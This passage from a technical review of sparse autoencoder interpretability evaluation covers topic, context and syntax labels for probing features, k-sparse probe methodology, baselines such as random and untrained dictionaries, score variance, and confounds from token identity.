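Girrbach and Akata turn their features into lists of words to compare the features with ordinary topic models. They learn a probability distribution over 5,000 words for each feature, so that the features active on a document predict its words. A separate background distribution, with a fixed weight of 0.3, accounts for words that are common everywhere. They then cluster the 3,072 features by the meanings of their words into any number of topics, and take the top 20 words of each topic.

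Two scores measure coherence, or how well the words in a list belong together. In intruder detection, which Chang and colleagues proposed in 2009, a judge sees five of a topic's 20 words and one word from another topic, and has to find the odd one out. In "gene, cell, protein, verdict, enzyme, tissue", the intruder is "verdict". A random guess is right 16.7 per cent of the time. For the other score, the judge rates the whole list from 0 to 100. Girrbach and Akata used Phi-4, a language model, as the judge for both. They also measured diversity, the average distance between the words of different topics, because a model could otherwise score well by repeating one good topic.

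The table gives averages over five collections of news, reviews and tweets for their SAE method and four of the eight competing topic models.

| Model | Intruder detection (%), 50 topics | 500 topics | Rating, 50 topics | 500 topics | Diversity, 50 topics | 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE topics | 54.3 | 40.5 | 77 | 71 | 3.67 | 3.57 |
| TSCTM | 44.6 | 21.7 | 70 | 18 | 3.87 | 3.70 |
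| CombinedTM | 40.9 | 31.8 | 70 | 51 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| AVITM | 38.7 | 31.1 | 69 | 60 | 3.36 | 3.13 |
| DVAE | 21.2 | 16.5 | 22 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.17 |

The SAE topics were the most coherent at every size, and their rating fell much less than most as the topics became finer. DVAE ended at chance level. But even with 50 SAE topics, the judge missed the intruder in almost half the trials, so a high rating does not mean that every word in a topic belongs there.

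These scores would also miss grammatical features. Girrbach and Akata removed function words such as "the" and reduced the rest to their dictionary forms, so the word list for a past-tense verb feature could only contain the content words that occurred with it. A topic can also have a coherent word list but be active on the wrong documents. They checked this separately by showing a language model one active and one inactive topic for each document and asking whether each was relevant. This check is closer to what the earlier discussion called correspondence.

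The merging step is the most useful part of the method for a test with topic labels. Researchers can group features until the groups are about as broad as the labels, without retraining the dictionary. A group may match a topic that no single feature matches, so researchers need to report results for groups and single features separately.

### Context

A document ID names a text without describing it. If a probe recognises question 12 among hundreds of questions, it may be using the subject of photosynthesis, an unusual unit of measurement or a habit of punctuation, and its score doesn't show which. Mistaking question 12 for another photosynthesis question lowers the score as much as mistaking it for one on contract law, and no one can test such a probe on new documents. Document IDs are still useful for measuring how easily a probe could recognise individual sources, for example when a high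 topic score might come from memorised questions.

A more informative label states what the earlier text contributes to the current word. Pronouns make this easy to see:

- The ferry served the islands until it flooded.
- The ferries served the island until it flooded.

Suppose "it" refers to a ferry in one sentence and to an island in another, and the two sentences share a topic and nearly all their vocabulary. A probe that identifies the referent at "it" must then use information that the model has carried forward. A label such as "vehicle" or "place" also recurs in other texts, unlike a document ID. Researchers should vary the order and number of the nouns, or the probe could succeed by learning that one kind of referent always comes first. Pairs like this take effort to write, and existing annotated texts contain many pronouns whose referent only becomes clear later in the sentence.

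Discourse state is a broader label for the situation at a given point in a text, such as who is speaking, whether a sentence is narration or quotation, or whether a passage poses a problem or solves it. Events divide a narrative into stretches in which one thing is going on. *Priors in Time*, by Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues, includes tests with events and speakers and a method designed to capture what context contributes.

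The method splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens can predict and a remainder:

$$\mathbf{x}_t \approx \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}_{p,t} + \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}_{n,t}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_{n,t} = \sigma\big(\mathbf{D}^{\top}(\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}_{p,t})\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{D}$ is a shared dictionary. The predictive code $\mathbf{z}_{p,t}$ is a weighted average of encoded earlier activations, and an attention layer sets the weights by comparing those activations with the current one. The novel code $\mathbf{z}_{n,t}$ is an ordinary sparse code for the rest of the current activation. Training minimises the error of the combined reconstruction. The preprint of *Priors in Time* calls the method Temporal Feature Analysis. The conference version calls it Temporal SAE, although it differs from the method of Bhalla and colleagues, which uses no attention layer and compares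 tokens only in the training loss.

On Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 73 to 79 per cent of the variance, about the same as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. But unlike their codes, the predictive code is not sparse and has direct access to earlier tokens, which matters for any comparison.

For the event test, Lubana and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event and to label the events. They inspected the labels and found that they matched their own sense of the stories. They computed the codes for every token, subtracted the mean, and compared the cosine similarity of tokens from the same event with that of tokens from different events. The predictive code showed substantially higher similarity within events. The novel code and the standard SAEs generally showed low similarity both within and across events.

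This is good evidence that the predictive code follows the course of a story, but weaker evidence that it represents events. In the example story, a girl admires the night sky until her friend opens a laptop and types a Python program, so the event boundary is also a boundary between prose and Python. Distance in the text is another confound. In a story of 120 tokens with three equal events, two tokens from the same event average about 14 positions apart, and two from different events about 53, so any code that changes slowly will show higher similarity within events. A fairer comparison would use pairs at the same distance, some with an event boundary between them and some without.

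Other results in the paper confirm that the predictive code changes slowly. Lubana and colleagues split the activations of stories into slowly and quickly changing parts of equal energy. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the similarities between tokens in each code matched those in each part. The predictive code scored 0.75 with the slow part and 0.18 with the fast part, and the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Three standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part, so they captured fast changes better but still picked up some slow ones. When the researchers clustered a story's tokens, the SAE codes tended to group occurrences of the same word, such as "and", from across the text.

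Speaker labels also look promising, but longer conversations with many turns would be needed to distinguish speaker from position. In 1,000 conversations from a chat dataset, only the predictive code cleanly separated the user's words from the assistant's. However, the researchers used the first 350 tokens of each conversation, and most of these excerpts contained a single exchange. The user's words therefore nearly always came first, which made speaker almost the same label as position.

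A final test used relations that exist only in the context. Lubana and colleagues placed nine unrelated words on a 3-by-3 grid, took a random walk of 500 steps between neighbouring words and gave the model the resulting list. With enough context, the model's predictions began to follow the grid. A probe for a word's place on the grid would be useless, because each place has the same word throughout a walk. Distances between codes are more informative, because only the walk makes two words neighbours. A plot of the predictive code showed the grid, while standard SAEs recovered only part of it. The researchers also replaced the last word's representation with that of another place on the grid. With the predictive code, this changed the model's next-word predictions as the grid would require for four of the nine places. The success rate is modest, but the test provides evidence about whether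 the model uses the information, which labels alone cannot establish.

### Syntax

Part of speech is mostly a property of individual words. "Photosynthesis" is a noun in every sentence, so a feature that detects the word also detects its tag. Syntax concerns how words combine, which part-of-speech tags leave out. In "The letters from the lawyer were in the drawer," the tags mark both "letters" and "lawyer" as nouns but don't show that "letters" is the subject of "were".

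| Word | Part of speech | Dependency relation | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| letters | noun | subject of "were" | 1 |
| lawyer | noun | object of "from" | 3 |
| were | auxiliary verb | root | 0 |
| drawer | noun | object of "in" | 2 |

The three nouns share a tag but differ in every other label. A dependency relation identifies the word that another word depends on and the type of dependence. Tree depth is the number of steps from a word up to the root of the sentence. It measures embedding, but it also tends to increase with sentence length and varies with the grammatical scheme. The table uses the scheme of spaCy's English models. Under Universal Dependencies, another widely used scheme, "drawer" is the root and "lawyer" has a depth of 2.

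Grammatical role is the part of the dependency label that distinguishes subjects from objects. It allows a simple control, because the same noun can fill both roles, as in "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". English subjects usually come first, so separating role from position requires sentences with other word orders.

Subject-verb agreement may be the best label for a language model, since the model has to predict the verb. At "lawyer", the model needs to retain that "letters" is plural in order to predict "were" instead of "was". Researchers can make both nouns singular or plural in all four combinations, so that the number of the nearest noun doesn't reveal the number of the verb, and train a probe at the word before the verb to predict the verb's number. They can also check whether the model gives the right verb a higher probability, which shows whether the information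 was present. But agreement covers only a small part of grammar.

Parser labels depend on the whole sentence, while an activation in a left-to-right model depends only on the words so far. In "She sent the doctor a letter" and "She sent the doctor to the ward", the activations at "doctor" are identical, but a parser labels the doctor as an indirect object in the first and a direct object in the second, so no probe can get both right. Part of any shortfall from 100 per cent may therefore come from the label, and it is often fairer to predict the label from the activation at a later word.

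#### Matching tags to tokens

SpaCy tags words, whereas the model produces activations for tokens. Researchers should tag the complete text before cutting out the last 20 tokens, because a tagger relies on neighbouring words. SpaCy and the model's tokenizer both record where each unit begins and ends, so each token can take the tag of the word it overlaps. Some tokens overlap two words. For example, Pythia's tokenizer splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", but spaCy splits it into "do" and "n't", so "don" overlaps both of spaCy's words. A simple rule is to drop such tokens and report how many there were.

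When a word has several tokens, the choice of which to label affects the results. At the first token, the model has not yet processed the rest of the word, so the tag may not be clear. Labeling every token gives long words extra weight. If a quarter of the words are nouns and nouns average 1.6 tokens against 1.1 for other words, nouns make up about a third of the tokens, which changes the accuracy achievable by guessing. Labeling only the last token avoids both problems, but a feature that fires at the start of words will then look worse than it is.

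#### Tagger errors and rare classes

Random tagging errors make good and bad dictionaries look more alike. For a label with two classes, let $a$ be the probe's accuracy on the true tags and $e$ the tagger's error rate. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e).$$

With an error rate of 5 per cent, true accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent are measured as 86 and 77 per cent, so a gap of ten points shrinks to nine. Systematic errors distort the comparison more. If a tagger labels every capitalised word in a heading as a proper noun, a probe can learn the same mistake, and a dictionary with a feature for capital letters scores higher for reproducing it. Exam questions contain many formulas, fragments and lists of options, which are harder to tag than ordinary sentences. Checking a few hundred tags by hand gives an estimate of the error rate $e$ for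 the text in use.

Rare classes hardly affect overall accuracy. If one token in a thousand is an interjection, a probe that never predicts interjections loses a tenth of a percentage point. Averaging the per-class accuracies weights every class equally, but small classes then add a lot of noise. For example, an accuracy of 50 per cent on 20 test tokens has a standard error of about 11 points. It is sensible to set a minimum class size before looking at any results, and to merge or drop classes below it.

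#### Garden-path sentences

In garden-path sentences, a word's usual part of speech conflicts with its role. In "The old man the boat", readers first take "the old man" as a unit, then have to reread "the old" as the subject and "man" as a verb. A feature that merely associates "man" with nouns misclassifies it here, and an automatic tagger may too.

For *Priors in Time*, GPT-5 wrote 50 garden-path sentences and an unambiguous control for each, such as "The sailors man the boat". Some controls added a comma instead of changing a word. Lubana and colleagues divided every sentence into subject phrase, verb and object phrase, averaged the codes within each part, and compared the averages by cosine similarity. They reasoned that the model cannot determine the parse until it reaches the object, so a code that reflects the ambiguity should remain compatible with every valid parse. The verb's similarity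 to the subject should then be about the same in both kinds of sentence, and its similarity to the object should be much higher.

The predictive code's similarities barely differed between garden-path and control sentences, while those of the novel code and the standard SAEs differed greatly. Similarly, when clustering the tokens of individual sentences, the predictive code linked "man" to the words that belong with it in the correct parse, while the SAE codes followed the misleading parse.

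This probably doesn't show correct parsing. The activation at "man" is exactly the same as in "The old man smiled", so it cannot contain the correct parse, and the researchers' prediction rightly allows for that. But they predicted and confirmed that the code stays the same, and a code that ignored grammar could also stay the same. The standard SAEs' codes could change simply because replacing "old" with "sailors" changes the words in the subject phrase. The expected closeness of verb and object is more informative, but the predictive code averages over earlier tokens, and a subject phrase at the start of a sentence has few of these. A stricter test would train a probe on ordinary sentences to recognise the object of a verb, then apply it at "boat", where the model has enough context to find the right reading.

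### The labels compared

| Label | Main confounds | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Exam subject | Level, question format, vocabulary | Quick first test, with high-school and college versions merged |
| Web domain | Genre, page layout, classifier errors | Testing a topic probe trained on another kind of text |
| Topic-model label | Vocabulary, by construction | Describing mixed documents and choosing a level of detail |
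| Human topic annotation | Disagreement between annotators | Small test sets that separate topic from style |
| Document ID | Anything constant within a document | Measuring how easily a probe can recognise a source |
| Event | Distance in the text, changes of vocabulary or format | Narratives, with pairs of tokens at matched distances |
| Speaker or discourse state | Position, style | Conversations with many turns |
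| Referent of a pronoun | Order and number of the possible referents | Showing that features carry earlier content to an unchanged word |
| Part of speech | Token identity, tagger errors | Broad check for grammatical information |
| Dependency relation or grammatical role | Word order, information that arrives later | The same noun in different roles |
| Tree depth | Sentence length, position, grammatical scheme | Testing for embedding in sentences of equal length |
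| Agreement | Number of the nearest noun | Balanced sentences, with a check on the model's own predictions |

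## Probing the labels and choosing baselines

Once every token has its labels, the test is to train a probe on the feature values and compare its score with that of a simpler baseline. The choice of baseline matters as much as the probe. An accuracy of 86 per cent from a five-feature probe is less impressive if a dictionary with random weights reaches 74 per cent on the same tasks.

### Fitting a k-sparse probe

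The usual method comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who used it to find individual neurons that respond to a given context. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to SAE features as part of a suite of eight tests, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used a close variant. For a yes-or-no label such as "biology", the usual method works as follows.

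1. Divide the texts into training, validation and test sets, keeping each document within one set wherever the label allows it.
2. For every feature $i$, compute the gap between its mean value on training tokens with the label, $T_1$, and on those without it, $T_0$:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{t \in T_1} z_{t,i} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{t \in T_0} z_{t,i}\right| .$$

3. Keep the $k$ features with the largest gaps.
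4. Fit a logistic regression to those $k$ values, with a penalty on large weights, and choose the strength of the penalty on the validation set.
5. Score the probe on the test set, then repeat for other values of $k$.

A label with many classes becomes one such question per class, and the final score is the average over classes.

The selection step must not use test tokens. Out of 16,000 features unrelated to a label, about 800 will pass a significance test at the 5 per cent level by chance, and selecting on the test set would pick the features that happen to match the label best on that set.

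Selecting features by the difference in their means is quick, and according to Karvonen and colleagues it performs about as well as more complex methods. But the difference depends on the feature's scale. Suppose one feature has the value 10 on a tenth of biology tokens, another has the value 0.5 on all of them, and neither fires elsewhere. The differences are 1 and 0.5, so a one-feature probe would use the first feature, although the second identifies biology perfectly. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation reverses the order. The method also doesn't account for redundancy, so the top five features may be near-copies of each other.

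The penalty in step 4 is commonly L1 or L2. An L1 penalty on the absolute values of the weights sets some of them to zero, whereas an L2 penalty on their squares shrinks all of them. Kantamneni and colleagues used L1 for features and L2 for raw activations, and tried ten strengths for each, from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{5}$. The search should be the same for both, because otherwise the comparison partly measures how much each was tuned.

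Turning a label with many classes into yes-or-no questions can make each class rare, and plain accuracy hides failures on rare classes, as with interjections. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on positive tokens and its accuracy on negative tokens, so a probe that always answers "no" scores only 50 per cent. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the probe gives a random positive token a higher probability than a random negative one. It doesn't depend on the threshold that separates yes from no, so it suits comparisons of representations. Balanced accuracy also tests whether that threshold still works on new text.

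Confidence intervals should treat documents, not tokens, as the independent units. An accuracy of 80 per cent on 20,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.3 points. If the tokens come from 1,000 questions and the probe gets each question entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard error is 1.3 points. A simple solution is to draw test documents at random with replacement, recompute the score, and repeat many times. When comparing two dictionaries, researchers should compute the difference between their scores within each draw, since both are scored on the same documents.

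### What a curve over k shows

The three invented dictionaries from the first section show why one value of $k$ is not enough. The table gives the best balanced accuracy of a linear probe that predicts whether a token comes from a history text. It also includes a fourth dictionary, in which one feature fires on every history token and on no other tokens.

| Dictionary | One feature | Two features | All features |
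|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crossed | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Graded | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Patchy | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The dense score, in the last column, is the same for the ideal and crossed dictionaries, even though only the ideal one has a history feature. The one-feature score distinguishes those two, but it doesn't distinguish the crossed dictionary from the graded one. The whole curve distinguishes all four dictionaries.

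In real dictionaries, a curve that starts high and soon levels off means a few features hold most of the information about the label. A slow climb means the information is spread across many features, perhaps because a broad topic has split into many narrow ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports scores for two public SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 65,000. On the SAEBench tasks, the larger one trailed by 3.4 points with one feature (0.722 against 0.756) and by 1.9 points with five (0.852 against 0.871). Feature splitting would produce this pattern. On a broader set of 113 tasks, however, both scored 0.763 with one feature, so the effect depends on the labels.

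### Why the dense comparison is unequal

An SAE's encoder computes the feature values from the current activation and nothing else. Whatever the features reveal about a label $y$ must therefore already be in the activation. In terms of mutual information,

$$I(\mathbf{z}; y) \le I(\mathbf{x}; y).$$

The predictive code in *Priors in Time* is outside this rule, because it also draws on earlier activations.

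A linear probe can still do better on the features than on the activation, even though the features contain no new information, because the encoder is not linear. Suppose an activation is a single number with the same values as the graded dictionary's topic feature. A linear probe cannot isolate history from this number. Now let one feature be the amount by which the number exceeds 5, and another the amount by which it exceeds 15, with both zero below their thresholds. The first feature minus four times the second gives 0 for biology, 5 for history, −5 for law and −35 for maths, so a single cut-off at 2.5 picks out history.

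A dense probe on 16,000 features also has about 21 times as many inputs as one on Pythia-160m's 768 activation dimensions, and about seven times as many as one on Gemma-2-2B's 2,304. A linear probe with $d$ inputs can fit any yes-or-no labelling of $d+1$ points in general position, so the larger probe can memorise far more of its training data. The extra non-linear inputs tend to raise the score, while memorising tends to lower it. Neither effect depends on the features being meaningful, so a gap between the two dense scores is little evidence about the dictionary.

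Two comparisons are more useful. The first uses the same number of dimensions from each representation, such as five features and five principal components. The second measures how close a probe on a few features comes to a well-tuned dense probe on the activation. The dense probe learns a single direction from the labels, while a one-feature probe uses a direction that the SAE found without them. The one-feature probe therefore usually does somewhat worse, and the size of the gap shows how closely the SAE's direction matches the label.

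SAEs can also learn different features from data that contains the same information. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, trained SAEs on two versions of the same synthetic data that differed only in how much they stretched each direction. An SAE concentrates on the stretched directions because errors there add more to its training loss. If one direction is stretched 100 times as much as another, an error of the same size before stretching adds 10,000 times as much to the loss. Undoing the stretching raised the average match between learned and true directions from 0.50 to 0.84 when the data came from 16 known factors in an unstretched space, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when the factors came from the stretched space. A label can therefore be easier to read from one dictionary than from another for reasons unrelated to what the language model encodes.

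### Baselines and what they rule out

| Baseline | What a dictionary's lead over it rules out |
|---|---|
| Dense probe on raw activations | An ordinary supervised probe would have read the label just as well |
| $k$ raw activation dimensions | Any $k$ coordinates would have done |
| $k$ principal components | Sorting the activation by variance is enough |
| Random dictionary of equal width and sparsity | The score comes from having many thresholded features to choose from |
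| Partly frozen dictionary | Training only part of the dictionary is enough |
| Dictionary trained on an untrained model | The label is readable from the words and the architecture alone |

#### Raw activations

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether features help in practice on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They probed the last token's activation in Gemma-2-9B. The baselines were five kinds of classifier on raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation AUC, so that test scores didn't influence the choice. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without, then compared the test scores. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE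 probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

Features brought no meaningful gain when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 per cent, or flipped up to half of the training labels, though they had expected features to help more under these difficult conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase. A feature that seems to represent a topic may likewise depend on one language or wording.

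Other researchers have found advantages for features. Bricken and colleagues (2024) reported a slight one on a dataset about bioweapons, and Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported one on several safety datasets. Both groups pooled feature values from all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, taking each feature's highest value in the text, the share of datasets on which SAE probes outperformed the baseline rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when they let the baseline use a learned weighted average over tokens. A weak baseline can therefore create much of an apparent advantage, but it does not fully explain the positive results. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that both sides of this dispute examined pooling, so settling it would require a comparison that uses the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

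In the three-label test, losing to a dense probe would count less against a dictionary than these results suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether features improve classification, which is a stricter test than whether a few features carry a label. They also concede that even a model's true features might help a probe only mildly.

Features can also reveal why a probe works. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, one feature reached an AUC of 0.82 while firing mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could also have discovered this with logistic regression, by running the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and inspecting where it responded most. But the feature made the flaw easier to notice, which is a modest benefit when checking labels for confounds.

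#### Raw dimensions and principal components

SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no probing tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAE features with an equal number of raw dimensions in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The raw dimensions scored 0.65, and all the SAEs scored significantly higher. Raw dimensions are a weak baseline, because there is little reason to expect a model to store a concept in one coordinate.

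Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, are a stronger baseline. Karvonen and colleagues computed them from 200 million activations. The SAEs' lead over principal components grew substantially as $k$ rose from one to five, which may mean that SAEs are especially good at capturing concepts that require several features. Researchers should choose components by the gap in class means, as they do features, because the components with the most variance may not capture the label at all. The two-property network of Lampinen and colleagues illustrates this problem.

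These scores do not apply directly to token labels, because SAEBench averages each feature over all the tokens of a text before probing. Averaging works for topic but would erase most of the information about which word is a noun.

#### Random and partly frozen dictionaries

Random dictionaries test whether learning good features matters at all. Besides the artificial-data experiment described earlier, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while restricting one part of the dictionary. They used three versions:

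- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, the patterns that each feature responds to are random. Training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

In the main results from Korznikov and colleagues, these baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. The baselines also came close on autointerpretation (0.87 against 0.90) and matched the trained SAEs on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The researchers conclude that current tests are not enough to show that features are meaningful.

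The result is important, but the baselines are less random than their names suggest. A direction equal to 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular target direction meets the soft-frozen rule, yet has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the target. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the rule still allows a lot of learning. The frozen-decoder baseline still trains the encoder, and a probe uses only the encoder's output. The frozen encoder is therefore the strictest of the three baselines for a label test.

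Chanin separates the two halves more clearly by damaging a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two ways. One version has random weights throughout but about the same number of active features per token as the original. The other keeps the trained encoder but shuffles the decoder's directions among the features. The probes use five features.

| Dictionary | SAEBench probing | Probing on 113 tasks | Editing facts |
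|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.291 |

The trained dictionary beat the random one by 11 to 14 points, so its encoder had learned something that helps with these labels. Shuffling the decoder ruined the edits but didn't change the probe results, so a probe score is evidence about when features fire, not whether their directions are right. The gap is wider than the one Korznikov and colleagues found, but their dictionaries and settings were different, and their baselines had learned more.

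The random dictionary's score of 0.744 is high partly because there are so many features to choose from. If activations encode a label along one direction, the best of 16,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions will have a similarity of about 0.08 to it, four times the typical value, and the selection step favors such features. Combining several of them raises the score further. Researchers should report the random dictionary's score next to the trained one's, especially for dense probes, where both dictionaries provide the same number of inputs.

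#### Untrained language models

A different control randomises the language model and trains the dictionary normally. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found that SAEs trained on such models also have features that look interpretable. Trained and randomised models get similar overall scores in several settings, which Lamsiyah and colleagues say shows that those metrics do not necessarily distinguish what a model has learned from structure that is there without training.

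Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own comparison. They trained SAEs on layer 10 activations from Pythia-1B, before and after the model's training, with 16,000 features and 100 million tokens each. On sparse probing, the SAEs for the trained model did much better than those for the untrained model, which did about as well as raw activation dimensions or worse. On autointerpretation, the two sets of SAEs scored only slightly differently, and both easily beat raw dimensions. Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring method, since Karvonen and colleagues asked a language model to pick out the texts on which a feature fires, while Heap and colleagues used a different procedure.

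The reply supports sparse probing more than it supports autointerpretation. Its results are also a reason for caution about label tests, because a probe on the raw activations of the untrained model still reached 84 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the trained one. An untrained network has learned nothing about professions or news topics, but its activations depend on the words in the text, and those words often indicate the label. A trained dictionary's score on a topic label therefore needs to be compared with the score achievable from the words alone.

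### How far to trust small differences

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that sparse probing scores fell within a narrow range. Sparsity strongly affected scores on many of the suite's tests, so they recommend training each design at several levels, from 20 to 200 active features per token, and comparing scores across the whole range. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that dictionaries with more active features made better probes. Comparing two designs at different sparsities may therefore only measure the effect of sparsity. The language model matters too. On the tests that use labelled concepts, Pythia-160m gave substantially different patterns from Gemma-2-2B, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents the concepts less well.

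Chanin measured how much the scores vary when nothing about the dictionary changes. He ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation over those runs, a difference between two dictionaries, each tested once, is reliable at the 95 per cent level only if it exceeds

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s .$$

| Probing test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
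|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench tasks, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SAEBench tasks, five features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 113 tasks, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 113 tasks, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The broader suite, which uses the datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and tunes the penalty by cross-validation, is much steadier. On the SAEBench tasks with one feature, a single run could not establish a gap of 0.03, which is the gap between trained and partly frozen dictionaries. Averaging repeated runs lowers the threshold. By Chanin's general formula, it is about $2.3s$ for three runs of each dictionary and $1.5s$ for five, although the values given in the paper are lower, at $1.6s$ and $1.0s$.

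Retraining a dictionary adds more variation. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, changing only the number of nested levels between variants. With a one-feature probe on the SAEBench tasks, a different variant came first in each of the three rounds. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants better than chance. Those seven included the one-feature and five-feature probes on the 113 tasks. The SAEBench probe tended to rank the variants in opposite orders with one feature and with ten (a rank correlation of −0.4), so almost any variant could have come first in a comparison that used one training run per variant and a single $k$.

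A steady score could still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Sparse probing scores tracked how well each SAE recovered the true feature directions. On tasks about a single known feature, the rank correlation between score and recovery was 0.70 when the probe used one SAE feature and 0.76 when it used four. It fell to 0.49 with 16, where almost every SAE scored above 0.99 although recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Small values of $k$, the number of features the probe uses, are therefore more informative, because on easy labels all dictionaries soon score near the maximum as $k$ grows.

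Two other SAEBench tests did badly. Both switch off the features most closely tied to one label and measure the effect on probes. In targeted probe perturbation, only the probe for that label should get worse if different labels have different features. At the standard setting, the test's scores had a correlation of −0.03 with true recovery. Spurious correlation removal tests whether switching off features for an attribute such as gender stops a biased probe from using it to guess a profession. It ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either test.

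These thresholds apply to whole-text labels, so a test with token labels needs its own thresholds. Setting them for a comparison like the one between Temporal and Matryoshka SAEs requires training each design at least three times on the same data at matched sparsity, then computing the spread separately for topic, context and syntax.

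## Controlling for token identity

A feature that fires only on "photosynthesis" helps a probe predict both part of speech and topic, because the word is nearly always a noun and usually appears in texts about biology. A probe could therefore predict both labels well from a dictionary of thousands of such features, even if they encode only the current token.

This is a realistic possibility. A language model's activation starts out as a vector for the current token, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it, so the token often remains easy to identify several layers later. Sparse training may also favour features for single words, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* with the help of a simplified model. In this model, the activations that accompany some behaviour, such as reasoning step by step,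 have two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\mathbf{v}_1 + b\mathbf{g} .$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ represents a fixed cue, such as a recurring word, and $a$ is its strength. The random vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything that varies between instances. Its average squared length is 1, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions.

Suppose a dictionary has one feature for each of the $k$ directions and pays the usual penalty $\lambda$ on the sum of the absolute feature values. The penalty lowers the cue's value by only $\lambda/2$. But the variable part consists of many small values, and the penalty sets most of them to zero. The expected share of its squared length that survives is at most

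$$\Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b} .$$

If $\lambda/b$ is 0.5, up to 48 per cent can survive with 16 variable directions, but only 0.3 per cent with 144. Ma and colleagues use this to motivate their experiments, not to describe real SAEs, because it leaves out how an SAE learns its directions.

### A baseline from the token alone

The control that takes the least compute is a table of how often each token has each label in the training texts. Wherever a token appears in the test texts, the control predicts that token's most common training label. Tokens that never occur in training get the most common label overall.

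For part of speech, this baseline is hard to beat. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, trained neural-network probes to predict grammatical labels in 11 languages from three kinds of word vector. BERT, a language model, computes a word's vector from the whole sentence. The other two kinds don't depend on the sentence. A one-hot vector only identifies the word, while a fastText vector also reflects the word's spelling and the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty about the label remained in English.

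| Label | Before probing | One-hot vector | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Dependency relation | 4.48 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Word identity alone removed 82 per cent of the uncertainty about part of speech, and BERT removed 94 per cent. In six of the 11 languages, the BERT probe did no better than the fastText probe. Dependency relations left more for context to explain, although the probe for these relations also received the vector of the word that the labelled word depends on. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part of speech is not a very informative label for this kind of test.

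The three-label test of Temporal SAEs compared dictionaries with each other and with raw activations, but all of these can carry token identity. Tracking single tokens does little to lower the contrastive loss on high-level features, because adjacent tokens usually differ. Token identity is therefore a bigger concern for the syntax scores, and for the dictionaries trained without that loss, than for the Temporal SAE's lead on topic.

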